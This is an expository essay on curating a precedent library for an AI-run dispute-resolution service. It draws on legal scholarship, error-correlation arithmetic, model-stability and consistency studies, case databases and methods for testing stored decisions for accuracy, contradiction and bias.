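In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer challenges the traditional common-law view that judges make rules best when deciding a real dispute, where they can see what a rule does to actual people. He argues that the case in front of a judge seems more typical than it is, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and the case they are deciding comes to mind most easily. Judges also want a fair result for the people in court, so they tend to choose whichever rule produces it most directly, even if that rule works badly elsewhere.

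Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court ruled that public officials suing for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Schauer doubts that the same judges would have chosen such a demanding rule if they had been asked to write one for libel in general, and notes that no other country had adopted it in the following forty years. He claims that the unusual facts shaped the rule, but does not claim that the rule is wrong.

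The lobby decision, which treated a courier's scan at the entrance as proof of delivery, could have arisen this way. The first buyer to complain may have already claimed six refunds that month, leading the AI to suspect fraud. The result may be right for that buyer but wrong for honest buyers who complain later.

Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor who studies the psychology of judging, agrees that single cases can mislead. His paper *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) describes an experiment in which people decided whether someone was liable for a defamatory post on an internet bulletin board. Favourable or unfavourable information about the defendant's character changed the verdicts. It also changed participants' views on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper, which has nothing to do with character, so sympathy for one party affected the general rule.

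It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. In Posner and Saran's simulated appeal, the defendant's character had no clear effect on GPT-4o's decisions, so a model may be less prone to sympathy than a judge. But a single case leaves much of a rule's scope open whether a judge or a model decides it, so part of the problem doesn't depend on psychology.

#### Would rules written in advance be better?

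A service could avoid the problem by writing detailed rules before any dispute arises, as legislatures do. Rachlinski argues that neither this method nor precedent is always better, because people who write rules in advance fail to foresee how others will use them. The US Congress passed the RICO statute to fight the mafia, and litigants later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Congress aimed the alternative minimum tax at a few wealthy people who paid no tax, but it grew into a major source of revenue. The drafters would have learned some of what they missed from a real dispute.

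Legislators can also fixate on a single case. In the late 1970s, toxic waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. Congress responded with a law that suited Love Canal, where families lived on top of waste dumped by one company that could pay for the cleanup. Rachlinski argues that the law worked poorly at sites that had no residents or had many polluters, some of them bankrupt. He compares this to overfitting in statistics, in which a model matches the quirks of its data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

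Rachlinski sees an advantage in the way courts return to a question many times from different directions. A dispute over a credit card's misleading introductory rate might reach one court because a customer wants money back, and another because the lender wants payment. In each version, a different party looks like the one asking for a favour. Over time, courts can compare the resulting rules and keep the most sensible one. The US Supreme Court has no equal whose rules it can compare with its own, so Rachlinski considers its mistakes harder to correct. A service that uses one model for every case is in a similar position.

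*Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), Emily Sherwin's reply to Schauer, offers another remedy. It argues that judges who study earlier cases see a wider range of facts and can better predict what a proposed rule would do. An automated service has an advantage over a court here. Before it admits the lobby decision, it can retrieve every archived dispute about a parcel left in a shared entrance and check who would have lost under the new rule. If the archive holds none, the curator should keep the holding narrow. Schauer also recommends deciding the first case on narrow grounds and leaving the general rule until the court has more experience.

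### Why ten agreeing decisions may count as two

A curator could also wait until several decisions agree before trusting any of them. This helps less if the decision-makers tend to make the same mistakes.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two decisions. It is 0 if a mistake in one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The average of *n* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/*n*. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger:

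σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Setting this equal to the variance of an average of independent measurements gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten decisions with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Error correlation | 10 decisions count as | 100 decisions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
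| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of decisions can never exceed 1/ρ, however many the service collects. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, a million agreeing decisions provide less evidence than two independent ones. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. In novel cases, where the AI is wrong 15% of the time, it would mean that when one decision is wrong, a second decision on the same dispute has a 57.5% chance of being wrong too. A service could measure its own correlation by running disputes whose correct outcomes it knows several times each and calculating how often the mistakes coincide.

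Using different models is more effective than running one model more often. Suppose two runs of the same model have an error correlation of 0.5, and runs of two different models have a correlation of 0.2. One decision from each of three models then counts as 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1, independent decisions, which is more than any number of runs of a single model could provide. The design sketch requires different operators or different architectures when two models must agree. Models from different companies can still share errors, so the service should measure the correlation rather than assume it is low.

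Errors can also be correlated when cases share a party or a piece of evidence. If ten decisions about late deliveries all involve one seller who submits the same courier report each time, a flaw in that report affects all ten. Akhtar and Freeman notice the same problem in their scoring system, which can count two arguments drawn from a single warranty claim separately even though they don't add independent support. A curator should look for agreement across unrelated parties and different sources of evidence. The facts should vary too, except for those that are supposed to decide the outcome. If the buyer wins whether the product is a drill, a lamp or a phone, the type of product probably doesn't matter and the holding can safely be broader.

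### Provisional status

These considerations suggest that a service should treat its first decision on a question as provisional until independent decisions confirm it. Sherwin similarly proposes that courts could wait until a significant number of cases have endorsed a rule before treating it as binding. Some civil-law systems already do something like this under the doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, which gives past decisions authority only after a long series of similar ones (Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*).

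The AI that decides a confirming case must not see the provisional precedent, because seeing it could cause an information cascade. The experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that adding a warning would not be enough.

Suppose the invented service requires two such blind decisions to agree with the first, and each of the three has a 15% chance of being wrong. The table is based on a simple model of correlation, in which the three decisions either all have the same outcome or are independent.

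| Error correlation | Candidates confirmed | Share of confirmed precedents that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 15% |

Two confirmations almost eliminate wrong precedents if the decisions' errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, nearly 10% of confirmed precedents are still wrong. That is higher than the AI's ordinary error rate of 5%. Repeating the decision with the same model could therefore give the curator false confidence, so at least one of the confirming decisions should come from a human or a very different model.

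If a blind decision disagrees with the first, someone should find out why. One decision may be wrong, or the two cases may differ in a way that nobody had noticed. If the cases differ, the disagreement shows where the holding stops applying, and the curator can write that limit into the record.

The wait for confirmation matters little for common questions, because the two blind decisions take up only 2 of the 100 or so cases that a typical precedent would guide. For a question that comes up once a year, confirmation would take two years, and a human review would be quicker.

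Schauer points out that once a court has announced a rule, people on the losing side of it tend to settle or give up, so the cases that could expose a mistake never reach a judge. If a service published the lobby decision immediately, buyers in flats might stop complaining, and the service would never receive the cases it needs to confirm the decision. It would be safer to tell the public that the question is still open.

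### How agencies and courts select precedents

Several institutions already choose a few precedents from many decisions. All of them select decisions made by people, so they are better evidence about how to organise selection than about how accurate a library of AI decisions would be.

#### American agencies

Many US government agencies hear appeals over matters such as benefits, immigration and patents. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022), some agencies treat all their appellate decisions as precedential and others only some. The conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also recommends that they include their procedures for designating and overruling precedents in their published rules. An October 2022 draft of the recommendation excluded summary decisions issued without an opinion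 and asked each agency to consider whether its decisions would be useful in future cases and whether their form suited that use. Form is easy to neglect in an automated service, but a decision written to tell two parties who won may leave out background that someone outside the dispute would need.

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which decides disputes over the validity of US patents, treats its decisions as routine unless the patent office designates them otherwise. Under the procedure adopted in 2018, anyone could nominate a decision. A screening committee considered the nomination, a committee of senior judges made a recommendation, and the director of the office made the final choice. A precedential decision binds the board in later cases. The office can instead label a decision "informative", which means it offers guidance but isn't binding.

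Public nominations would suit a dispute service, because users often notice an important question before the operator does. But nominations also let frequent litigants promote the decisions they like, so the curator should check who is nominating what. The director's role has a similar weakness, because a political appointee who chooses which decisions bind the judges can change the law without deciding any cases.

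#### Unpublished opinions

The US federal courts of appeals designate more than four in five of their opinions as "unpublished", which means that the opinions do not bind later panels of the same court. Anyone can still read most of them online. The courts began issuing unpublished opinions on a large scale in the 1970s, when their caseloads were growing quickly. They generally publish only opinions that establish or clarify a rule or have wider public importance.

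The main objection to denying some decisions precedential force is that it hides law or lets a court avoid standing by what it has decided. In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), a taxpayer's refund claim had arrived one day late. The court had rejected the same legal argument eight years earlier, but in an unpublished opinion, which the taxpayer argued it was free to ignore. The judges held that they had to follow the opinion, and that the rule denying such opinions precedential force was unconstitutional. The full court later withdrew that ruling because the government had paid the refund, so the question stayed open.

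In 2015, Justice Clarence Thomas criticised an appeals court for leaving a 39-page opinion unpublished even though one of its judges had dissented. He saw little reason for this except to avoid making binding law. A curator should consider long opinions with dissents, because leaving them out would make the library look more settled than it is.

The best defence of unpublished opinions is that a good precedent takes much longer to write than a good decision, because the judge must anticipate how others will apply each sentence to future cases. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), another appeals court relied partly on this reasoning to uphold its restrictions on citing unpublished opinions. A national rule now prevents federal courts from banning the citation of unpublished opinions issued since 2007, so lawyers can cite them in argument, but the rule does not require courts to follow them.

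A dispute service could copy this compromise by letting parties search the anonymised archive and cite any decision in it, while the AI automatically retrieves only the admitted precedents. If parties could not search the archive, a large seller could build a private one from its own disputes and know much more than its customers about how the service decides.

#### China's case database

The closest large-scale equivalent to a curated library is China's People's Court Case Database. It opened to the public in February 2024 with 3,711 cases, and judges must search it when they hear a case, according to Mondaq's *The People's Court case database is open to the public*. By 23 December 2025 it contained 5,216 "reference cases", according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. These rank below a separate group of "guiding cases" but above other decisions.

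Very few Chinese judgments become reference cases. The country's general archive of judgments holds more than 140 million documents, according to China Justice Observer, so there is roughly one reference case for every 27,000 of them. Courts across the country submit cases, as do law firms, universities and a middle school. The Supreme People's Court reviews every case for its value as a reference before uploading it, according to China Daily's *Online archive enhances public's legal awareness*. China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024) outlines the court's 2024 regulations, which include separate entry procedures for cases from outside the courts and rules on searching the database and adjusting its contents.

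Such a small library is likely to leave gaps. China Daily's *Feedback from NPC deputies help top court upgrade case database* (2026) reports that the court broadened the range of cases in 2025, particularly those on technology and business, after suggestions from national lawmakers, including a researcher concerned about the legal risks of new technologies. New kinds of dispute have few decided cases to choose from, so admitting only well-established examples will tend to leave out the areas where people most need guidance.

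### How strict should the gate be?

Akhtar and Freeman propose a "promotion gate" that an AI decision must pass before it can enter the store of precedents that the agents search. A human steward reviews the AI's arguments and can reject, change or add to them. The system records who promoted each decision. A reviewer can later demote a decision, and the system then flags the decisions that relied on it so they can be reexamined.

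The gate is only a design. The demonstration software works through one sensor on an invented site, uses precedents its developers loaded in advance, and never adds a verified decision to them. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect on the quality of decisions or on reviewers' workload. The nearest evidence is from Xiong and colleagues' agent-memory experiments, in which a strict filter did better than storing everything.

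A stricter gate lets in fewer wrong precedents but also turns away more correct ones. The invented service has 500 candidates a year, of which 425 are right and 75 wrong. Suppose a moderate gate admits 400 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, while a strict gate admits 200 and 2. If each question comes up in 100 later cases, the number of wrong decisions depends on how well the AI copes with a question that has no precedent:

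| Gate | Precedents admitted | Share wrong | Errors if the AI alone is wrong 5% of the time | Errors if the AI alone is wrong 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 0 | – | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Admit everything | 500 | 15% | 6,500 | 7,500 |
| Moderate | 420 | 4.8% | 2,420 | 4,060 |
| Strict | 202 | 1% | 1,852 | 5,236 |

The strict gate is better if the AI handles questions that no precedent answers well. It rejects 225 correct precedents, but the AI seldom needs them. If the AI keeps getting these questions wrong 15% of the time, the moderate gate is better, because its guidance prevents more errors than its extra 18 wrong precedents cause.

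The 5% column may be too optimistic because it is based on the assumption that a question becomes easy after its first appearance, even if the AI never receives an answer to it. Some questions do become easier, for example when the first dispute was confusing only because of poor evidence. Others stay hard because the rules are ambiguous. These also tend to produce inconsistent results, with one buyer winning and the next losing on the same facts, and the error counts do not measure that unfairness.

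The standard for admitting a precedent should vary by question. The curator could have the AI decide a sample of disputes on each question without any precedent and see how often its answers conflict. Where they rarely conflict and human checks find few errors, as might happen with double charges, the service can reject any doubtful precedent. Where the answers vary widely, the service should have its reviewers look for a usable precedent and admit one with a narrow scope, even if some doubt remains.

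## Testing stored decisions for accuracy, consistency and bias

Most tests of a candidate precedent look for signs that the decision is unreliable, such as a different result on a second attempt. A decision that passes may still be wrong, so people also have to check a sample of the library.

### Deciding the dispute again

The simplest test is to have the same model decide the dispute repeatedly, without seeing any precedents, and count how often the result changes. A few repeats are not enough. If a model reaches the opposite result in 10% of runs, five repeats will miss this 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and twenty will miss it 12% of the time. Twenty runs for each of the invented service's 500 candidates would add 10,000 decisions a year, a fifth of its normal workload.

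Models from 2024 could give different answers to the same hard legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had an AI model summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, then asked three other models who should win. They asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with settings that minimised randomness. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

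A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. A reviewer who saw only one answer from a pair would probably have approved it.

Ordinary disputes are easier than appeals that divided the judges, and newer models may be steadier, so these rates are a poor guide to how stable a service would be today. Even a stable model can be inaccurate, though. Claude 3.5 was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but it agreed with the real court in 52.9% of its answers, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. It therefore makes sense to send a candidate to a human when the model's answer changes, but not to rely much on a steady answer when deciding whether to admit it.

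### Asking a different model

A second model can catch the first model's consistent mistakes only if it does not make them too. In the same experiment, the three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, but with the court only 46% to 54%.

These figures show how little the agreement was worth. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which two models match the court, and *g* the rate at which they match each other. The share of answers in which both match the court is

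(a + b + g − 1) / 2

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were both right in (0.539 + 0.529 + 0.793 − 1) / 2, or about 43%, of answers. They agreed in 79% of answers, so when they agreed they were right about 54% of the time, which is no better than GPT-4o on its own. A curator who used Claude to confirm GPT-4o's decisions would have learned almost nothing about whether those decisions were right.

The same figures imply that the two models' errors had a correlation of about 0.58. For the two pairs that included Gemini, it was 0.41 and 0.44. At those levels, three models from three companies count as only about 1.5 independent decisions.

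Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer two possible explanations. The models may have learned from similar texts by similar methods, or the summaries may have favoured one side, whereas the court had the full record. A dispute service could easily recreate the second problem by giving every model the same AI-written summary, so the confirming model should read the original evidence.

#### When one side usually wins

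High agreement is also easy when most cases end the same way. In the marketplace disputes that Sun and colleagues collected, sellers won 62.6% of the time. A program that always chose the seller would have matched the human juries about as often as the best of the 14 single models they compared, which matched 63.5% of the time.

Two AI models can agree on most disputes and still differ widely in how often they favor one side. In a 2026 experiment, staff of Kleros, a company that resolves disputes through panels of volunteer jurors, gave AI models 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Their article *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, reports that ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' total. Claude ruled for customers almost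 five times as often, yet the two models must have agreed on at least 82 of the 99 cases, because both ruled for the exchange in nearly all of them.

The team then replaced Opus 4.7 with its successor, Opus 4.8. The result changed in 11 cases. Ten of those went from a win for the customer to a win for the exchange, raising the exchange's win rate from 86% to 95%. If changes had been equally likely to favor either side, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 1% of the time.

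One of the changed cases involved a charge of about $60 on a card the customer had not used since 2022. The exchange produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. Opus 4.7 found the case for fraud strong and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 found the exchange's defence weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

The two versions agreed on 89% of the cases, which sounds high. But two deciders with the same win rates who paid no attention to the facts would agree 82% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

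κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.889 − 0.822) / (1 − 0.822), or about 0.37, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A curator should look at kappa as well as the raw percentage.

The Kleros team recommends panels of several models, and its company sells panel decisions, so it has an interest in showing that single models are unreliable. The sample is also small. Even so, the result is a warning for any service that updates its model. A library built with Opus 4.7 would contain customer wins that Opus 4.8 would have refused, so the curator should repeat the tests after every update.

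### Changing the facts

Some details, such as the parties' names, the order of their statements or a spelling mistake, should never affect a result. The curator can change one of these and run the case again. Because the result may also change by chance, the curator needs to compare several runs of each version. If the buyer loses 3 of 20 runs under one name and 12 of 20 under another, the name probably affected the result.

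Another useful test is to change a fact that should help one side and check that the result doesn't move against that side. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this test to an AI model that decided whether to release defendants on bail, by altering their criminal records. A worse record should never make release more likely, but the model moved in the wrong direction in 78 of 1,560 cases, or 5%. Each pair of decisions that breaks this rule contains at least one error, so the test can reveal a problem with the model even when nobody knows which decision is wrong.

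A similar test can check whether a precedent's stated holding is accurate. The record of the cordless drill decision lists as a decisive fact that the buyer complained promptly. The curator can change the facts so that the buyer complained three weeks later, then run the case again. If the model still orders a refund, the timing was not decisive, and the curator should rewrite the holding or reject the candidate.

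### How many precedents to check by hand

None of these tests can catch a mistake that every model makes in every version of a case. To estimate how many such mistakes are in the library, people must review a random sample of it. If a share *q* of the precedents is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong ones is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 2% of precedents are wrong, a sample of 150 will include none of the wrong ones about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048). By the same formula, if reviewers check 300 precedents and find no errors, the curator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number checked.

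| Precedents checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

These figures assume a large library. A sample of the same size covers a larger share of a small library, so it is slightly more informative. If a library has 500 precedents and 10 are wrong, a sample of 150 will miss all 10 less than 3% of the time.

Even when an audit finds errors, it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 6 of 300 precedents are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. Reviewers also miss errors. If they overlook 30% of wrong decisions, a clean audit of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%. The curator can measure how often reviewers miss errors by hiding some decisions with known mistakes in the sample and counting how many they find.

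#### Checking the busiest precedents first

A simple random sample gives every precedent the same chance of being picked, but some guide far more cases than others. Suppose the invented service has 500 precedents, and the 50 most used account for 90% of its 50,000 retrievals a year. Each of those 50 guides 900 cases a year, while each of the other 450 guides about 11. If the precedent is followed in 80% of those cases, an error in one of the 50 causes about 720 wrong decisions a year, compared with about 9 for an error in one of the rest.

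A random sample of 150 precedents would cover about 30% of the retrievals. If the reviewers instead checked all 50 frequently retrieved precedents and a random 100 of the others, they would cover 92% with the same amount of work.

Another method is to pick 300 past disputes at random and check the precedent retrieved for each one. This estimates the share of disputes that received a wrong precedent, which determines how many errors the library causes. Reviewers would read only about 80 different entries, because about 270 of the 300 disputes would have used one of the 50 frequently retrieved precedents.

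The curator should not ignore the quiet precedents altogether, because a wrong one could still be unfair to a small group, as in the lobby example.

### Finding precedents that contradict each other

A reviewer who checks precedents one at a time can approve two that conflict. A computer can find many of these conflicts by comparing the facts of the cases. This method comes from the work of the philosopher John Horty, who examines how past decisions can constrain later courts while leaving them free to deal with new situations (Horty, 2025).

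The test starts with a list of the facts in each case that favour the claimant and those that favour the other side. A later case is at least as strong for the claimant as an earlier one if it has all of the earlier case's favourable facts and no adverse facts that the earlier case lacked. If the claimant won the earlier case, the claimant must also win the later one. The same rule applies in reverse to the other side.

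Suppose a library contains three decisions about missing parcels, and a fourth dispute arrives. This example is adapted from one about trade secrets in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025).

| Case | Facts for the buyer | Facts for the seller | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doorbell video shows no delivery | Courier's scan; buyer has made several recent claims | Buyer |
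| 2 | Doorbell video shows no delivery; buyer complained the same day | Courier's scan | Seller |
| 3 | Buyer complained the same day | Courier's scan | Seller |
| 4 | Doorbell video shows no delivery; buyer complained the same day | Courier's scan; buyer has made several recent claims | Undecided |

Cases 1 and 2 contradict each other. The buyer in Case 2 had the same video as the buyer in Case 1, had also complained promptly and had no recent claims, but lost. Case 3 does not conflict with Case 1, because its buyer had no video.

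The contradiction becomes a practical problem in Case 4. The buyer has an extra favourable fact compared with Case 1 and no new adverse ones, so the buyer must win. But the seller has an extra favourable fact compared with Case 2 and the buyer has nothing new, so the seller must win. An AI that retrieves only one precedent will follow whichever text looks more similar.

The curator should run the test before admitting a candidate. According to *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a new decision respects precedent only if adding it leaves the collection consistent. A collection of 500 precedents has 124,750 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. Listing the facts accurately is the slow part, and if an AI does it, people need to check its lists.

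#### What the test found in real and artificial data

Researchers have run the test on several large datasets. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) treated each record as a decided case and calculated the share that no other record contradicted. One dataset contained facts about defendants in Florida and came from COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The researchers recorded each case's outcome as whether the defendant actually reoffended.

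| Dataset | Records | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants, by whether they reoffended | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| Simplified defendant records, relabelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch law on compensation for harm, labelled by a legal formula | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Invented welfare benefit, labelled by a formula | 99,988 | 48.5% or 71.1% |

The Florida score is low because the recorded outcome is whether a person reoffended, which nobody decides by following earlier cases. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with a simple rule based on age and previous offences, the inconsistency disappeared. These datasets show several ways to misread a low score, but they don't show what score a good precedent library should reach, because none of them contains judgments in actual disputes.

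A few unusual records can cause most of the conflicts. One 49-year-old woman with no previous offences reoffended. Under the test, everyone with a worse profile should also have reoffended, so her record conflicted with those of 2,296 people who had not. A curator who finds hundreds of contradictions should therefore count how many involve each precedent and start by reviewing the precedents with the most.

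The test can also fail if a fact helps one side in some cases and hurts it in others. The invented welfare benefit paid for visits to a spouse in hospital. The hospital had to be nearby for an in-patient but far away for an out-patient, so distance had no fixed effect. The consistency score depended on which direction the statistical method happened to assign to distance. When the researchers removed such facts, consistency rose to 100%. In a dispute service, a two-week delay before complaining might count against a buyer with a broken drill but help a buyer whom the seller had told to wait for a late parcel.

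Missing facts can make good decisions look inconsistent. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) tested the risk scores that COMPAS itself produced. Between 0% and 14% were consistent, depending on the type of score and the method. The researchers concluded that this was probably because COMPAS had used information missing from the dataset, such as drug problems. Before deciding that a precedent is wrong, the curator should check whether the full case file contains a fact that explains the difference.

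In the same study, an odd result exposed an error in the data. When the researchers tested the program's recommended levels of supervision, consistency rose from 84% to 100% after they switched from raw risk scores to scores on a ten-point scale. That should have been impossible, because the conversion should keep people in the same order. They found that the dataset gave a 7 to one person with a raw score of 0.14, and an 8 to another with a lower raw score of 0.11. As far as they knew, nobody had noticed the error before, although many researchers had studied the data.

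If a service records too many facts, however, almost any two cases will differ in some way, so the test will rarely find a conflict. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a system with 26 possible facts, which allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. It suggests splitting each case into smaller issues. In its example, no issue has more than five parts, so none has more than 32 combinations. A dispute service could test "did the parcel arrive?" separately from "did the buyer complain in time?"

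#### Which precedent to follow in the meantime

The test shows that two decisions contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. Until someone finds out, the AI needs a rule for choosing between them. Courts often rank decisions by authority and then by date. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) turns this practice into a formal procedure. It first removes decisions that a court later overruled, and some that a court made without knowing of a binding precedent. It then selects the decisions of the highest court and follows the most recent one.

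The procedure treats two decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because the second court would not have had time to read the reasons for the first. If two such decisions come from the same court and conflict, they tie, and the procedure permits either result.

A dispute service could rank decisions by a human panel above those by a single reviewer, and both above decisions by AI alone. Under this ranking, if a human decided Case 1 and the AI decided Case 2, the buyer in Case 4 would win.

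Ranking by date makes less sense for AI decisions than for court rulings. A later court often knows about the earlier ruling and has a reason to depart from it, such as a change in society. An AI that never retrieved the earlier precedent has not reconsidered it, so its decision is closer to one made in ignorance. The log of retrieved precedents shows whether the AI retrieved the earlier one. Without that check, a rule that favours the latest decision would let each new version of the model gradually replace the library with its own preferences.

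### Checking that a precedent fits the case

Even a correct and consistent precedent causes errors if the AI applies it to the wrong dispute. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested a way for people or AI models to filter out precedents that do not fit. The system retrieves up to 15 similar past cases. The decision-maker marks each as a precedent or "doesn't apply", and the system works out the result from those marked as precedents.

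The study tested this method on two tasks. In one, people from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the other, two groups of paid participants rated how toxic social media posts were. Each group's earlier decisions or ratings served as the right answers. Compared with written guidelines, the method raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and by 21 to 33 points for AI models in four of the five groups. The difference in the fifth group was not statistically significant.

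The human participants also gave their own final answer after reading the cases. In the four groups that had improved, these free answers were not significantly better than answers based on written guidelines. People seem to have been better at judging whether two cases were alike than at deciding what should follow. The exception was a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, for which the free answers scored 20 points higher than the guideline-based ones.

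These were quick judgements about online comments, and "accuracy" meant agreement with the group, so the size of the gains may not carry over to disputes about money. The method is still useful for auditing. When reviewers check 300 past disputes and the precedents used in them, they can also mark whether each precedent applied. If the system often retrieves a precedent that reviewers usually mark as inapplicable, its holding is probably too vague, and the curator can narrow it without changing the result.

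The experiment also suggests that retrieving more than one case helps. Accuracy was unpredictable when the system retrieved only one or three cases, and in some groups it kept improving up to about ten.

### Measuring bias

Comparing how often different groups win is a reasonable first check for bias, but groups often bring different kinds of dispute. Suppose the AI treats all sellers alike, and sellers win 80% of disputes when they used tracked delivery and 30% when they did not. If large sellers use tracking much more often, they will win more often overall.

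| | Tracked disputes | Untracked disputes | Total wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sellers | 900 (720 wins) | 100 (30 wins) | 750 | 75% |
| Small sellers | 300 (240 wins) | 700 (210 wins) | 450 | 45% |

Large sellers win far more often even though the AI is not biased towards them. Statisticians call it confounding when a difference in the cases looks like a difference in treatment. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the sellers' high win rate in the marketplace disputes they studied, which is that sellers are professionals who know the rules and may hold evidence that is easier to verify. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence, but the quantity did not help them much.

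Confounding can also hide real bias. Suppose buyers who write in English and buyers who write in Spanish both win half of their disputes. Half of the English speakers have strong evidence and win 80% of the time, and the other half have weak evidence and win 20% of the time. Three quarters of the Spanish speakers have strong evidence but win only 65% of the time, and the rest have weak evidence and win 5% of the time. The overall rates are equal, but a Spanish speaker is 15 percentage points less likely to win than an English speaker with the same quality of evidence.

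A curator can test stored decisions for bias by comparing similar cases, but has to choose carefully what counts as similar. If the AI underrated evidence in Spanish, for example, matching cases by the AI's own ratings of evidence strength would hide that bias. It is safer to match cases on facts the AI did not judge, such as whether a tracking number exists.

#### Running the same case for different parties

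A more direct approach is to change only the party and decide the same dispute again. The curator can replace a well-known company's name with that of an unknown shop, or translate a dispute and have a fluent speaker check the translation. Because the facts stay the same, differences in the mix of cases cannot explain the result.

Suppose the curator runs 200 disputes through the model in both English and Spanish, and the result differs in 20 of them. If 10 of the changes hurt the Spanish speaker and 10 help, the model is probably just unstable. If 15 hurt and 5 help, bias is the more likely explanation, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

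This method works less well for repeat players, the companies that appear in hundreds of disputes. Much of their advantage comes from keeping better records and knowing better how the service decides, and hiding the company's name doesn't remove that advantage. The curator should therefore also compare repeat players with one-time parties in disputes where both sides submitted the same types of evidence.

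#### Which differences are unfair?

Even with perfect data, the curator would have to decide what equal treatment means. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a CUNY teaching page, describes a dispute over this question. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the rate at which COMPAS wrongly flags people as likely to reoffend should be the same in every racial group. The company behind COMPAS argued that a given score should mean the same thing in every group. Statisticians later proved that a program generally cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

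The same conflict can arise in a dispute service. Suppose the AI wrongly rejects 10% of valid claims and wrongly accepts 10% of invalid ones in every group. In a group where 800 of 1,000 claims are valid, it accepts 740, of which 97% are valid. In a group where 500 of 1,000 claims are valid, it accepts 500, of which 90% are valid. An accepted claim is therefore less likely to be valid in the second group, even though the error rates are the same.

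Equal error rates are probably the better goal for a dispute service, because they give an honest claimant the same chance in either group. To measure them, people must check a sample of decisions from each group. With 300 decisions per group and error rates near 5%, a gap under about 3.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so people need to check a larger share of the decisions from small groups than from large ones.

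#### A consistent library can still be biased

A library in which the seller wins every dispute would pass the contradiction test, because it contains no buyer's win to contradict the others. Making decisions more consistent can also make them more one-sided. In the Kleros experiment, Opus 4.8 applied a stricter and more consistent rule than Opus 4.7 about who had to prove what. It required customers to prove their claims from the documents, and it interpreted unclear contract terms in the exchange's favour. The rule was the same for everyone, and one of the 11 changes helped a customer. But the exchange wrote the contract and would normally hold the login and payment records, so such a rule will usually favour it.

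Running the same case under different names would not expose this bias, because every customer faces the same rule. The curator has to examine the rule and check which party usually holds the evidence it requires. In the dispute over the $60 charge, a precedent could instead require the exchange to produce its authentication records before the customer has to prove anything. No statistical test of the library can determine whether that is fairer, because the question is about the rules.

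## Collusion, selective settlement and anomaly detection

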